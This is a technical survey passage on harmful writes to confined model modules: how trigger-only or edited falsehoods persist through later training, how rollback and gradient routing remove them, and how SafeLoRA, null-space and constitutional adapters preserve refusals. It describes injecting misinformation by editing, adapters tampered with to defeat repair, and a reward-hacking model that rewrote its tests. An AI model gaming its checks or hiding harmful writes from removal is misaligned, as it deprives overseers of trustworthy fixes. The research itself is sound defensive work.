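A harmful write is an update that stores false, malicious or value-changing content in a module. Sparse memory fine-tuning protects old knowledge by steering later updates away from the slots that hold it. This also protects harmful writes from later training on good material.

### How often later training reaches a slot

Suppose a memory has a million slots and each training step changes 500 of them. If the training program picked slots at random, a given slot would escape one step with a probability of 0.9995, and a thousand steps with a probability of

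(1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

So there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the thousand steps changed it. After 10,000 steps the chance would be over 99%.

Whether later training changes the slots that hold a harmful write depends more on the subject of that training than on its amount, because the program picks slots that the current batch reads often and general text reads rarely. Suppose a false claim about a rare drug sits in slots that the model reads only for that drug, and one batch in 100,000 mentions the drug. Even if the program changes those slots whenever the drug comes up, a thousand steps have only about a 1% chance of changing them. The chance is zero if no later batch mentions the drug, and almost 100% if one batch in 100 does.

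Harmful writes that act only on a hidden trigger are probably the hardest to remove through further training. Ordinary training material rarely contains the trigger, so training seldom reads or changes the memory slots that hold these writes.

A harmful habit could also become locked in by accident. If the developer uses only web text as the TF-IDF background, training may write the habit into slots that the model reads in every conversation. If the developer later adds conversations to the background, those slots will rank low, and further training will largely leave them unchanged.

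The model that Lin and colleagues trained on trivia still scored well on the whole set at the end, which suggests that many early facts survived hundreds of later updates. A false fact would presumably have lasted as well. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a small model with neurons set aside for memorising repeated texts. Some memorisation also seemed to enter the shared neurons at first, but further training reversed it. Further training may not reverse a confined write in this way.

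### Changing a slot without correcting it

Even when later training reaches a slot, it may not undo the harm. Suppose a harmful write adds the vector d to a slot's value, and a later update adds an unrelated vector e of the same length. The share of the harmful component that remains is

1 + (e·d)/‖d‖²

If a memory value has 1,024 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.03, so an unrelated update of the same size as the harmful write shrinks or grows the harmful component by only about 3%. An update reliably cancels that component only if the new material contradicts what the harmful write taught. Many unrelated updates could add enough noise to obscure it, but the model might then give a different wrong answer.

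Something similar happens in knowledge editing, which rewrites individual facts in a model's existing weights. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited a model to say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris. After fine-tuning on other material, the model answered "London".

### Harmful edits and how they decay

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, used editing to insert misinformation and bias. One of their methods, ROME, writes a new key-value pair into a feed-forward layer. Editing with ROME raised the rate at which Llama3-8B repeated false claims about everyday subjects, such as that vaccines contain microchips, from 1% to 90%. For false claims about specialised science, the rate after editing was 52%.

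After an edit that added a single sentence with a gender stereotype, the model also made more biased guesses about gender, race, religion and sexual orientation in unrelated questions. Its general knowledge hardly changed. Averaged over five biased edits, its BoolQ score went from 62.4% to 62.0% and its NaturalQuestions score from 35.8% to 35.9%. Edits that corrected errors had similarly small effects, so such scores cannot show whether an update was harmful.

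The spread of bias may not carry over to memory layers, because ROME changes a matrix that the model uses for every token. Chen and colleagues also tested their models immediately after editing, so their results do not show how long the harm lasts.

Cheng and colleagues measured how long harmless edits to ordinary weights last, and found that later fine-tuning usually weakened them, often substantially. In one case, Llama2 gave the edited answer to 93% of questions before adapter training on common-sense problems and 50% afterwards. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) likewise reports that edited facts are lost more easily than facts the model held before editing, around 80% of which were kept.

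AlphaEdit tries to avoid interference by confining its edits to directions that existing knowledge barely uses. With 100 edits to Llama2, adapter training lowered AlphaEdit's success rate by 35 percentage points, compared with 10 for MEMIT, which lacks this restriction. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite these directions because its loss does not depend on them. Memory slots differ because training cannot change a slot that the selection rule leaves out. The decay of ordinary edits is therefore weak evidence that harmful writes to slots would also fade.

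Edits also decayed when the edited layers stayed frozen. When Cheng and colleagues trained only the other layers of Llama2, the success rate of 1,000 edits fell from 100% to 60%. When they trained only the edited layers, it fell to 58%. They conclude that training selected layers removes more edits than training all layers, but the all-layer figures in that comparison match their results for a different model, GPT2-XL. In their main results for Llama2, adapters on all layers removed about as many edits as training selected layers did. Still, it seems clear that changes elsewhere in a model can disable an edit. Later learning has much less scope to do this if it can change only memory slots.

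Further training can also make a false edit start to work. One edit was meant to make a model give an actress's mother tongue as English instead of French, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning on unrelated material, it answered "English". A harmful write that has no effect when first tested could therefore take effect after later training.

### Harmless training after harmful training

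Broad misalignment can also outlast a round of harmless training. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (February 2026), Gulati and Raval trained a rank-128 adapter for Gemma3-4B, which handles images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked the adapted model 250 unrelated questions about other images. Another model rated three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and they averaged the worst rating for each question.

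The released model scored 1.37, and the harmful training raised its score to 70.71. Gulati and Raval then trained the model on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject, which lowered the score to 40.79. When they instead steered the activations away from misalignment, the score fell to 50.36 at best.

This result comes from one small model after one round of repair, and another round might have helped more. Safe examples on the same subject as the harmful ones might also work better, since a few appeared to reverse the misalignment in the experiment by Rao and colleagues. But training on an unrelated subject might repair memory layers even less well than it repaired the adapter. An adapter acts on every token, so the harmless training could change all of its weights, whereas in a memory table it might not change the harmful slots at all. On the other hand, the effects of a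 harmful write to those slots might also spread less widely.

### Rolling back a write

Confinement also makes repair easier. Before each training step, the operator can save the old values of the slots that the step will change. At two bytes per number, this takes about 1 megabyte for 500 slots, while saving every weight of the same 1.3-billion-weight model would take 2.6 gigabytes per step. If the latest write proves harmful, copying the old values back restores the previous model exactly. Setting the slots to zero would also delete whatever they held at release.

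Removing an older write is harder. After n updates, the table of values is

V = V₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The operator can subtract a harmful update dₖ, but the training program calculated every later update with dₖ in place. Suppose a harmful write raises one number in a slot from 0 to 3. Storing a later, correct fact requires that number to be 5, so training adds 2. Subtracting the 3 leaves 2 instead of 5, and the model may get the correct fact wrong.

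Subtracting a write removes it cleanly if the write is independent of the others, which is not the case for trained memory slots. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a memory that stores facts from the text a model is currently reading as a sum of vectors. The vectors for a fact depend only on its own passage, so the system can recompute and subtract them. With five facts stored, recall was 82.5%. After one fact was subtracted, recall was 4.3% for that fact, close to chance, and 84.1% for the other four.

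The operator can repair the model more reliably by restoring the parameter values saved just before the harmful write and repeating all later training. This requires having kept the training material, some of which may be private.

Exact repair would mean repeating nearly all the later training. With one memory layer and plain SGD, a batch that reads no altered slot produces exactly the same update as before, so the operator could reuse the original update. But a full batch in the trivia experiment makes about 524,000 reads. Even if the model reads the 500 altered slots a hundred times less often than average, about 93% of batches would read at least one of them. Reusing the original updates for batches that barely use those slots might be a good approximation.

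### Facts in many slots and slots with many facts

A log also helps an operator remove a fact stored across hundreds of slots, because it lists every slot a write changed. Without a log, the operator would have to ask the model about the false claim and see which slots it reads. The model reads different slots for different wordings, so the operator would probably miss some. Missing a few could matter, because a model can sometimes recall a fact from a small part of the slots that store it.

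When facts share slots, restoring those slots to their earlier values may remove useful knowledge along with the harm. Facts on the same subject probably overlap the most. So a company that removes a false claim about one of its products should retest the model, especially on what it learned about that product after the claim was written.

Harm can also spread through text when a model writes its own study material, as some continual-learning systems do, because the model may repeat a false belief in text used for later updates. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) deals with a similar problem in AI agents' written memories. Its method records which summaries and reflections came from which original memories, so deleting a memory can also delete what the agent derived from it. A log of slot changes would need similar records of where each piece of training text came from.

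### Merged adapters and missing records

Detaching an adapter that holds many updates removes the useful ones along with the harmful one. Keeping one adapter per update avoids this, but the system then has to choose among them.

A developer can't simply detach an adapter after merging it into the model's weights, but one who kept the adapter's file can subtract it, leaving only small rounding errors. Later adapters were trained with the first one in place, though, so they may depend on it, just as later memory writes may depend on earlier ones.

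If nobody kept the file, the change may still be detectable in the weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed up to 94% of knowledge edits without knowing what the edits were. Reversing every edit also removes useful corrections, so *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) presents a way to undo only chosen edits. These methods target edits to individual facts, and a merged adapter that has learned a whole task may be harder to separate from the original weights.

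### Harm that comes to light late

Repair also depends on someone noticing the harm. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can use a model's outputs and activations to detect edits made by ROME and MEMIT. However, *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, points out that such classifiers must be trained on known edits. They also perform poorly on some editing methods, especially when the test questions differ from the training examples.

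Once someone notices a harmful answer, the operator can try to trace it by listing the memory-layer slots the model read while producing it and searching the log for writes that changed those slots. This will turn up many unrelated writes, because the model makes 12,800 reads to produce a 100-token answer. If reads were spread evenly, about six of them would land on the 500 slots changed by an unrelated write. The operator would need to rank the writes by how much they contributed to the answer, then temporarily restore the old values for each likely cause and see whether the answer changes.

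The longer a harmful write stays in the model, the more later updates may depend on it. A rollback can't reverse what people or other systems have already done on the model's advice.

### Routing unwanted learning into removable parts

Developers can also prepare for removal during training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that controls which weights each piece of data can change. For a batch of unwanted material, the training program sets the gradient to zero outside a chosen region, which the developer can delete later.

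In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and used it to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Text labelled as biology changed only the removable weights. For some of the other text, they switched those weights off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. This avoids much of the dependence that makes old memory writes hard to remove. Text without a confident label could change both parts.

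After deletion, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain the performance of an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, which disrupts a trained model's activations on a subject, needed only 13 million. A model trained on carefully filtered data, and so never taught the subject in detail, also needed 92 million, so deletion slowed relearning about as much as filtering did.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained one model with a separate removable module for each of several subjects. In a test on children's stories, removing the module for one topic left the model as good at that topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. When the topic was instead filtered out of the training data, the equivalent figure was 65%. The remaining ability comes largely from what the stories have in common, which neither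 method can remove.

Both methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to mixture-of-experts models that were already trained. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from the experts that the model used more for hazardous text than for general text. They then trained only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on general text.

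Deleting the new experts was not enough by itself. In Intern-S2, it lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Jin and colleagues then applied a light RMU treatment to the remaining experts, which brought it down to 29.6%. They also measured how much of the knowledge returned after ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, without life-science material:

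| Model | Removable experts, before | Removable experts, after | RMU alone, before | RMU alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Removable experts kept much more of the knowledge out. But Jin and colleagues put the experts back during fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards, so the experts could absorb what the model relearned. Someone who downloads the public version would fine-tune it without the experts, so more of the knowledge might return to the remaining weights.

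*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to learning after release. The researchers froze Qwen3-8B and added two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. The model learned arithmetic puzzles through reinforcement learning, but it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answers. When a monitor flagged an attempt as cheating, training on that attempt changed only the adapter to be deleted. Training on other attempts changed both adapters.

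With both adapters active, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the disposable adapter reduced cheating to almost zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When every attempt updated both adapters, deleting one still left a cheating rate of about 22%. The benefit therefore came from sending the bad examples to the disposable adapter, not just from having an adapter that could be deleted.

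The method can also remove useful learning, because unflagged attempts train the disposable adapter too. Ward and colleagues reduced this problem by sometimes training the permanent adapter alone. Without that training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six simpler environments.

Routing doesn't need perfect labels, but at least some of the harmful material must be flagged before the model learns from it. Ward and colleagues warn that removal can fail when the unflagged examples differ too much from the flagged ones. A false claim that everyone accepted at the time would go into the permanent part like any other fact, and the operator would still need the log to remove it.

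## Safety constraints and repairs for confined updates

Rollback and gradient routing help with harm that someone has noticed or flagged, but training on harmless material can also weaken refusals. A developer can guard against this by constraining the update, repairing the finished adapter, or adding a module trained for safety.

### Projecting an update onto the alignment difference

SafeLoRA, which Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training data. It uses only the weights of an aligned chat model and those of the matching base model. For each matrix, it takes the difference

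V = aligned weights − base weights

and treats the main directions in V as the ones that matter for safety. Let D = BA be the trained update and Π(D) the part of it that lies in those directions. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, describe a rule with a threshold τ:

if cos(D, Π(D)) < τ, replace D with Π(D)

Suppose an update has a strength of 3 inside these directions and 4 outside them. Its similarity to its projection is 3/5 = 0.6, so with the default threshold of 0.5, SafeLoRA leaves the whole update unchanged. If the strengths were 2 and 4, the similarity would be 0.45, and SafeLoRA would remove the part outside these directions.

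The method relies on V being a good guide to safety. But post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so V contains much besides refusals.

### The closest safe update

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a gradual one. They find the main input and output directions of V and split the update into four parts. One part lies inside both sets of directions, two lie inside only one set, and the last lies outside both. They then look for the corrected update D′ that minimises

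½‖D′ − D‖² + ½ Σᵢ λᵢ‖D′ᵢ‖²

The sum covers the three parts that are not fully inside. The parts are at right angles to each other, so each has its own solution:

D′ᵢ = Dᵢ / (1 + λᵢ), with λᵢ = Eᵢ / (E₁ + 0.05E)

Eᵢ is the squared size of part i, E₁ is that of the part fully inside, and E is that of the whole update. Suppose E₁ is 4, the two half-inside parts have squared sizes of 2 each, and the outside part has a squared size of 12. Then E is 20 and the denominator is 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5, so the method shrinks the half-inside parts to 71% of their strength and the outside part to 29%.

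Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters for two small chat models on 19,000 harmless instruction-following examples and 1,000 harmful ones. They then compared several corrections, including RESTA, which adds a fixed safety vector to the model's weights:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Llama-3.2-3B: instruction following | Gemma-3-4B: attack success | Gemma-3-4B: instruction following |
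|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Plain adapter | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| Closest safe update | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

SafeLoRA restored most of Gemma's refusals but none of Llama's. The closest safe update worked on both, although Llama lost some of its new skill. The attack success rates come from a search for standard refusal phrases, so they don't show how harmful the answers without those phrases were.

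The method did much worse in a comparison by Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (*You Snooze, You Lose*, 2026). When they applied it to adapters trained on eight professional subjects, the average attack success rate fell only from 54.1% to 43.6%. This may be because their adapters had moved further from the released model, since their training allowed up to 500 passes through the data, compared with three for Marchenko Breneur and colleagues.

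### Null-space training

Another approach stops the adapter from acting on harmful requests at all. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, first run harmful prompts through the released model and collect the vectors that reach each layer as the columns of a matrix X. They then train the adapter in this form:

output = W′x + BAPx

The fixed matrix P keeps only the part of x that lies in the null space, the set of directions orthogonal to every column of X, so PX = 0. The adapter therefore adds nothing to any vector in X, no matter how training changes A and B. W′ is the frozen matrix, adjusted so that the model is unchanged when training begins.

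Suppose the layer's inputs have three components and the third is always zero on the collected prompts. The adapter may then respond only to the third component. If a differently worded harmful request has a third component of 0.1, the adapter will respond to it, though perhaps weakly.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths problems mixed with 10% harmful examples. With a plain adapter, the model gave harmful answers to 56.0% of unseen malicious prompts and solved 23.8% of the maths problems. With null-space training, it gave harmful answers to 3.6% of the prompts and solved 28.0% of the problems. With SafeLoRA, it gave harmful answers to 36.0% of the prompts. The rate of harmful answers with null-space training stayed at or below 3.6% when the harmful share of the data ranged from zero to 20%.

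The full method also starts the adapter from the parts of W that matter least on harmful prompts. Without that step the harmful rate was 5.2%, and without P it was 52.0%, so P provides most of the protection. The rate also depended on the number of harmful prompts used. It was 24.8% with only 120 and settled at 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

The algebraic guarantee covers only the tokens of the collected prompts. It keeps the first word of the reply to those prompts unchanged, but later words can change because the model processes the reply with the adapter active. The 520 prompts that Zhang and colleagues used also probably contain more tokens than the layer has input directions. If so, there may be no completely unused directions, and P would have to include some nearly unused ones, which would make the guarantee approximate.

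Like replay, the method needs stored harmful prompts, but it doesn't need example refusals. It also acts at every training step, so it is less vulnerable to the later drift that Springer and colleagues describe than a check of the first gradient is. In a memory layer, the corresponding constraint would block updates to every slot that the model reads when processing the stored prompts.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

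SafeLoRA and the closest safe update both assume that safety occupies a subspace that a developer can find once and reuse. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace may be incomplete or entangled with other learning. They cite *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct* (2025), by Shah, Ponkshe and colleagues, as questioning whether safety is linearly separable in a model's weights or activations.

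Arazzi and colleagues tested the assumption by training pairs of adapters for Qwen2.5-7B. One adapter in each pair learned a subject such as medicine or law, and the other learned the same subject with safety examples mixed in. The difference between the two is the correction that would make the first one safe. Corrections for different subjects had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028, whereas an adapter and its own safer version had a similarity of 0.207. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no single direction can repair every adapter.

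This is good evidence that safety training changes the weights differently in each case. It is weaker evidence that no shared correction could work, because very different weight changes can have the same effect. RESTA's fixed vector restored most refusals, but both models then followed instructions worse than at release.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained adapters on refusals and compared the eight leading input directions of each update with the eight leading directions of the original matrix. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1, versus over 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They argue that the adapter stores safety in a nearly separate subspace and so leaves other abilities intact.

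But these matrices have thousands of directions, and two random directions would also be nearly at right angles. Intruder dimensions resemble none of the original directions either, and they cause forgetting. The two studies also address different questions, because a safety update could avoid a model's strongest directions and still have to differ from one adapter to the next.

### Translating unsafe adapters into safer ones

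Someone who downloads an adapter often has neither its training data nor safety examples. For this situation, Arazzi and colleagues built networks that take an adapter's weights and produce a safer version. They trained the networks on pairs like those described above, with several adapters for each of eight subjects.

One network makes small corrections and preserves most of the adapter's knowledge. A more aggressive one pushes adapters for different subjects towards nearly the same weights, which erases much of what they learned. A router combines the two for each matrix:

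repaired = (1 − g) × careful + g × aggressive

It calculates g from simple statistics of the matrix, such as its mean and variance. In a test on 1,568 matrices, g had a correlation of 0.85 with the size of the correction that safety training had made.

Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights, translation lowered the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%. The repaired adapters kept about 88% of their knowledge, measured by how closely their answers resembled the original ones. On questions with known answers, accuracy fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for adapters trained with safety examples from the start.

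Arazzi and colleagues measured the starting rate of 70% with adapters attached to base models, which had no trained refusals to lose. Their experiment shows that translation can add refusals to an adapter, but not how well it would restore refusals that a chat model had lost.

The results were weaker on 14 adapters from a public website, where the share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Two of these adapters became more harmful. A publisher who has the translation networks can design an adapter to defeat them. In one test, the repaired adapter answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% without the tampering.

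### Safety training through an adapter

Safety training itself can also be confined to an adapter. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, started from three models that were good at reasoning but often answered harmful requests. Full fine-tuning on refusals made them safer but worse at maths, science and programming. Rank-1 adapters made them about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning. For the largest model, training only 16 middle layers was often enough.

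Their explanation uses a simplified linear model in which the old and new tasks depend on separate input directions. If the adapter has rank r and the new task needs rank s, the loss on the old task is at most about

C(r − s)/d

where C is a constant and d measures how many directions the old ability is spread over. With r = 8 and s = 1, the limit is 7% of C if d is 100, but 70% if d is 10. Safety training should therefore do less damage to a complex ability such as reasoning than to a simple one. In keeping with this, adapters gave a poor trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where the ability to preserve was instruction following.

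Mou and colleagues, however, got good results with larger instruction-tuned models. They measured the success of jailbreaks, conversation quality on a ten-point scale, and knowledge on the MMLU exam:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: jailbreaks | Qwen2.5-7B: conversation | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B: jailbreaks | Llama-3.1-8B: conversation | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 7.65 | 70.4 | 18.3% | 7.43 | 54.5 |
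| Full, refusals only | 0.1% | 6.64 | 67.2 | 0.1% | 6.06 | 9.3 |
| Full, general examples added | 16.3% | 6.80 | 68.8 | 15.3% | 7.10 | 63.4 |
| Adapter, refusals only | 7.8% | 7.64 | 69.5 | 0.5% | 7.31 | 53.5 |

Full fine-tuning on refusals alone nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks, but Llama lost most of its score on the knowledge exam, partly because models trained this way refused harmless questions. The adapter avoided most of this damage. The conflict with the Qwen2-1.5B result may come from differences in model size or choice of tests, so it is unclear when a safety adapter preserves other abilities.

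### Adapters trained on a constitution

Refusing is a fairly simple disposition. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tried to put a broader set of values into an adapter. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The documents included stories about an AI character and conversations in which an assistant gives difficult advice, but none contained a harmful request or a jailbreak.

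They also generated a control set from a handbook about careful work that said nothing about values. They trained a rank-4 adapter on each set and subtracted one from the other:

ΔW = B₁A₁ − B₂A₂

The first product comes from the constitution and the second from the handbook. Subtracting one from the other removes what the two adapters have in common, such as the style of the generated documents. An operator can then apply αΔW and raise α when a conversation looks suspicious.

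Lowet and Kurzeja trained the adapters on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B and attached them to its chat version. The constitution adapter alone raised the rate of successful defence against multi-message jailbreaks by about 15 percentage points, and using the difference between the adapters raised it by about 30. The difference also almost eliminated the model's leaks of embarrassing information in simulated office tasks. Written safety instructions worked well in short conversations but lost their effect when a long text separated them from the attack, while the adapters kept working.

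The control adapter made the model easier to attack, another case of harmless training weakening safety. The constitutional adapter raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 points and made the model worse at coding and using tools. Effects were generally smaller in three other model families.

These adapters are direct evidence that keeping a module small does not limit it to storing facts. The combined adapter has about 426,000 parameters, roughly 0.01% of the model's weights, yet it changes the model's behavior in situations unlike any in the adapter's training documents.

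### Reading safety scores alongside capability

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that a safety score for a fine-tuned model means little unless the model has learned its task and can still write coherent answers. They trained adapters for four chat models on tasks with checkable answers and tested the adapted models with 1,840 harmful prompts. After training on multiple-choice science questions, some models replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that rates the safety of answers, often marked these meaningless replies as unsafe.

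They then compared the most accurate plain adapter with two versions of SafeLoRA, one chosen for safety and the other for accuracy. Each cell gives task accuracy followed by the share of answers rated harmful:

| Model and task | Plain adapter | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 68.5% / 6.9% | 49.7% / 2.5% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science with reasoning | 74.1% / 3.6% | 67.7% / 3.3% | 69.9% / 6.7% |
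| Qwen3-4B, maths | 72.8% / 8.5% | 78.1% / 6.6% | 79.1% / 6.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 86.9% / 48.7% | 84.8% / 4.5% | 85.9% / 5.8% |

On the Llama maths task, the safest version loses nearly 19 points of accuracy, while the most accurate version loses less than one point and is almost as safe. The fall from 48.7% to 4.5% in the last row probably overstates the gain in safety, because SafeLoRA also made the model's answers more coherent.

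Null-space training kept Gemma-2-9B's harmful answers at 2.8%, but the share of maths problems it solved fell from 77.2% at release to 70.2%. The update was safe but taught the model nothing useful, and a plain adapter did no better. On Llama-3.2-3B, the closest safe update kept only about 60% of the gain in instruction following.

Judging adapter-translation networks by attack success alone would favour the wrong one. With Llama-3.1-70B, the aggressive network reduced the average attack success rate to 5.3%, compared with 20.6% for the combined method, but it lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, compared with only 0.6 for the combined method. The test on downloaded adapters is more convincing on this point, because Arazzi and colleagues counted only coherent harmful answers and found that the share of broken replies hardly changed.

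### One update or many

A model that keeps learning would need protection through hundreds or thousands of updates. The experiments described here tested SafeLoRA, null-space training, the closest safe update, adapter translation and constitutional adapters on a single update each. The main tests of routing penalties on refusals also covered one round of training. The evidence for replay comes from three successive tasks, and the evidence for orthogonal adapters comes from four.

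Mou and colleagues tested safety adapters over three rounds, adding new kinds of jailbreak each time. Llama's jailbreak rate fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while its conversation score dropped from 7.43 to 7.16. Because every round trained for safety, the experiment doesn't show whether a safety adapter would still work after a series of ordinary updates.

Corrections that leave part of an unsafe change in place could fail gradually. In the example above, the closest safe update kept 29% of the part outside the alignment directions. If the developer merged four such updates that all pushed the same way, the retained parts would add up to more than one uncorrected update.

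An exact null-space constraint would avoid this build-up for the stored prompts, because no update could change the model's activations on them. But prompts collected at release won't cover harmful requests about things the model learns later, such as a new pesticide. The developer would have to keep adding prompts, and each addition could leave fewer directions available for later updates.
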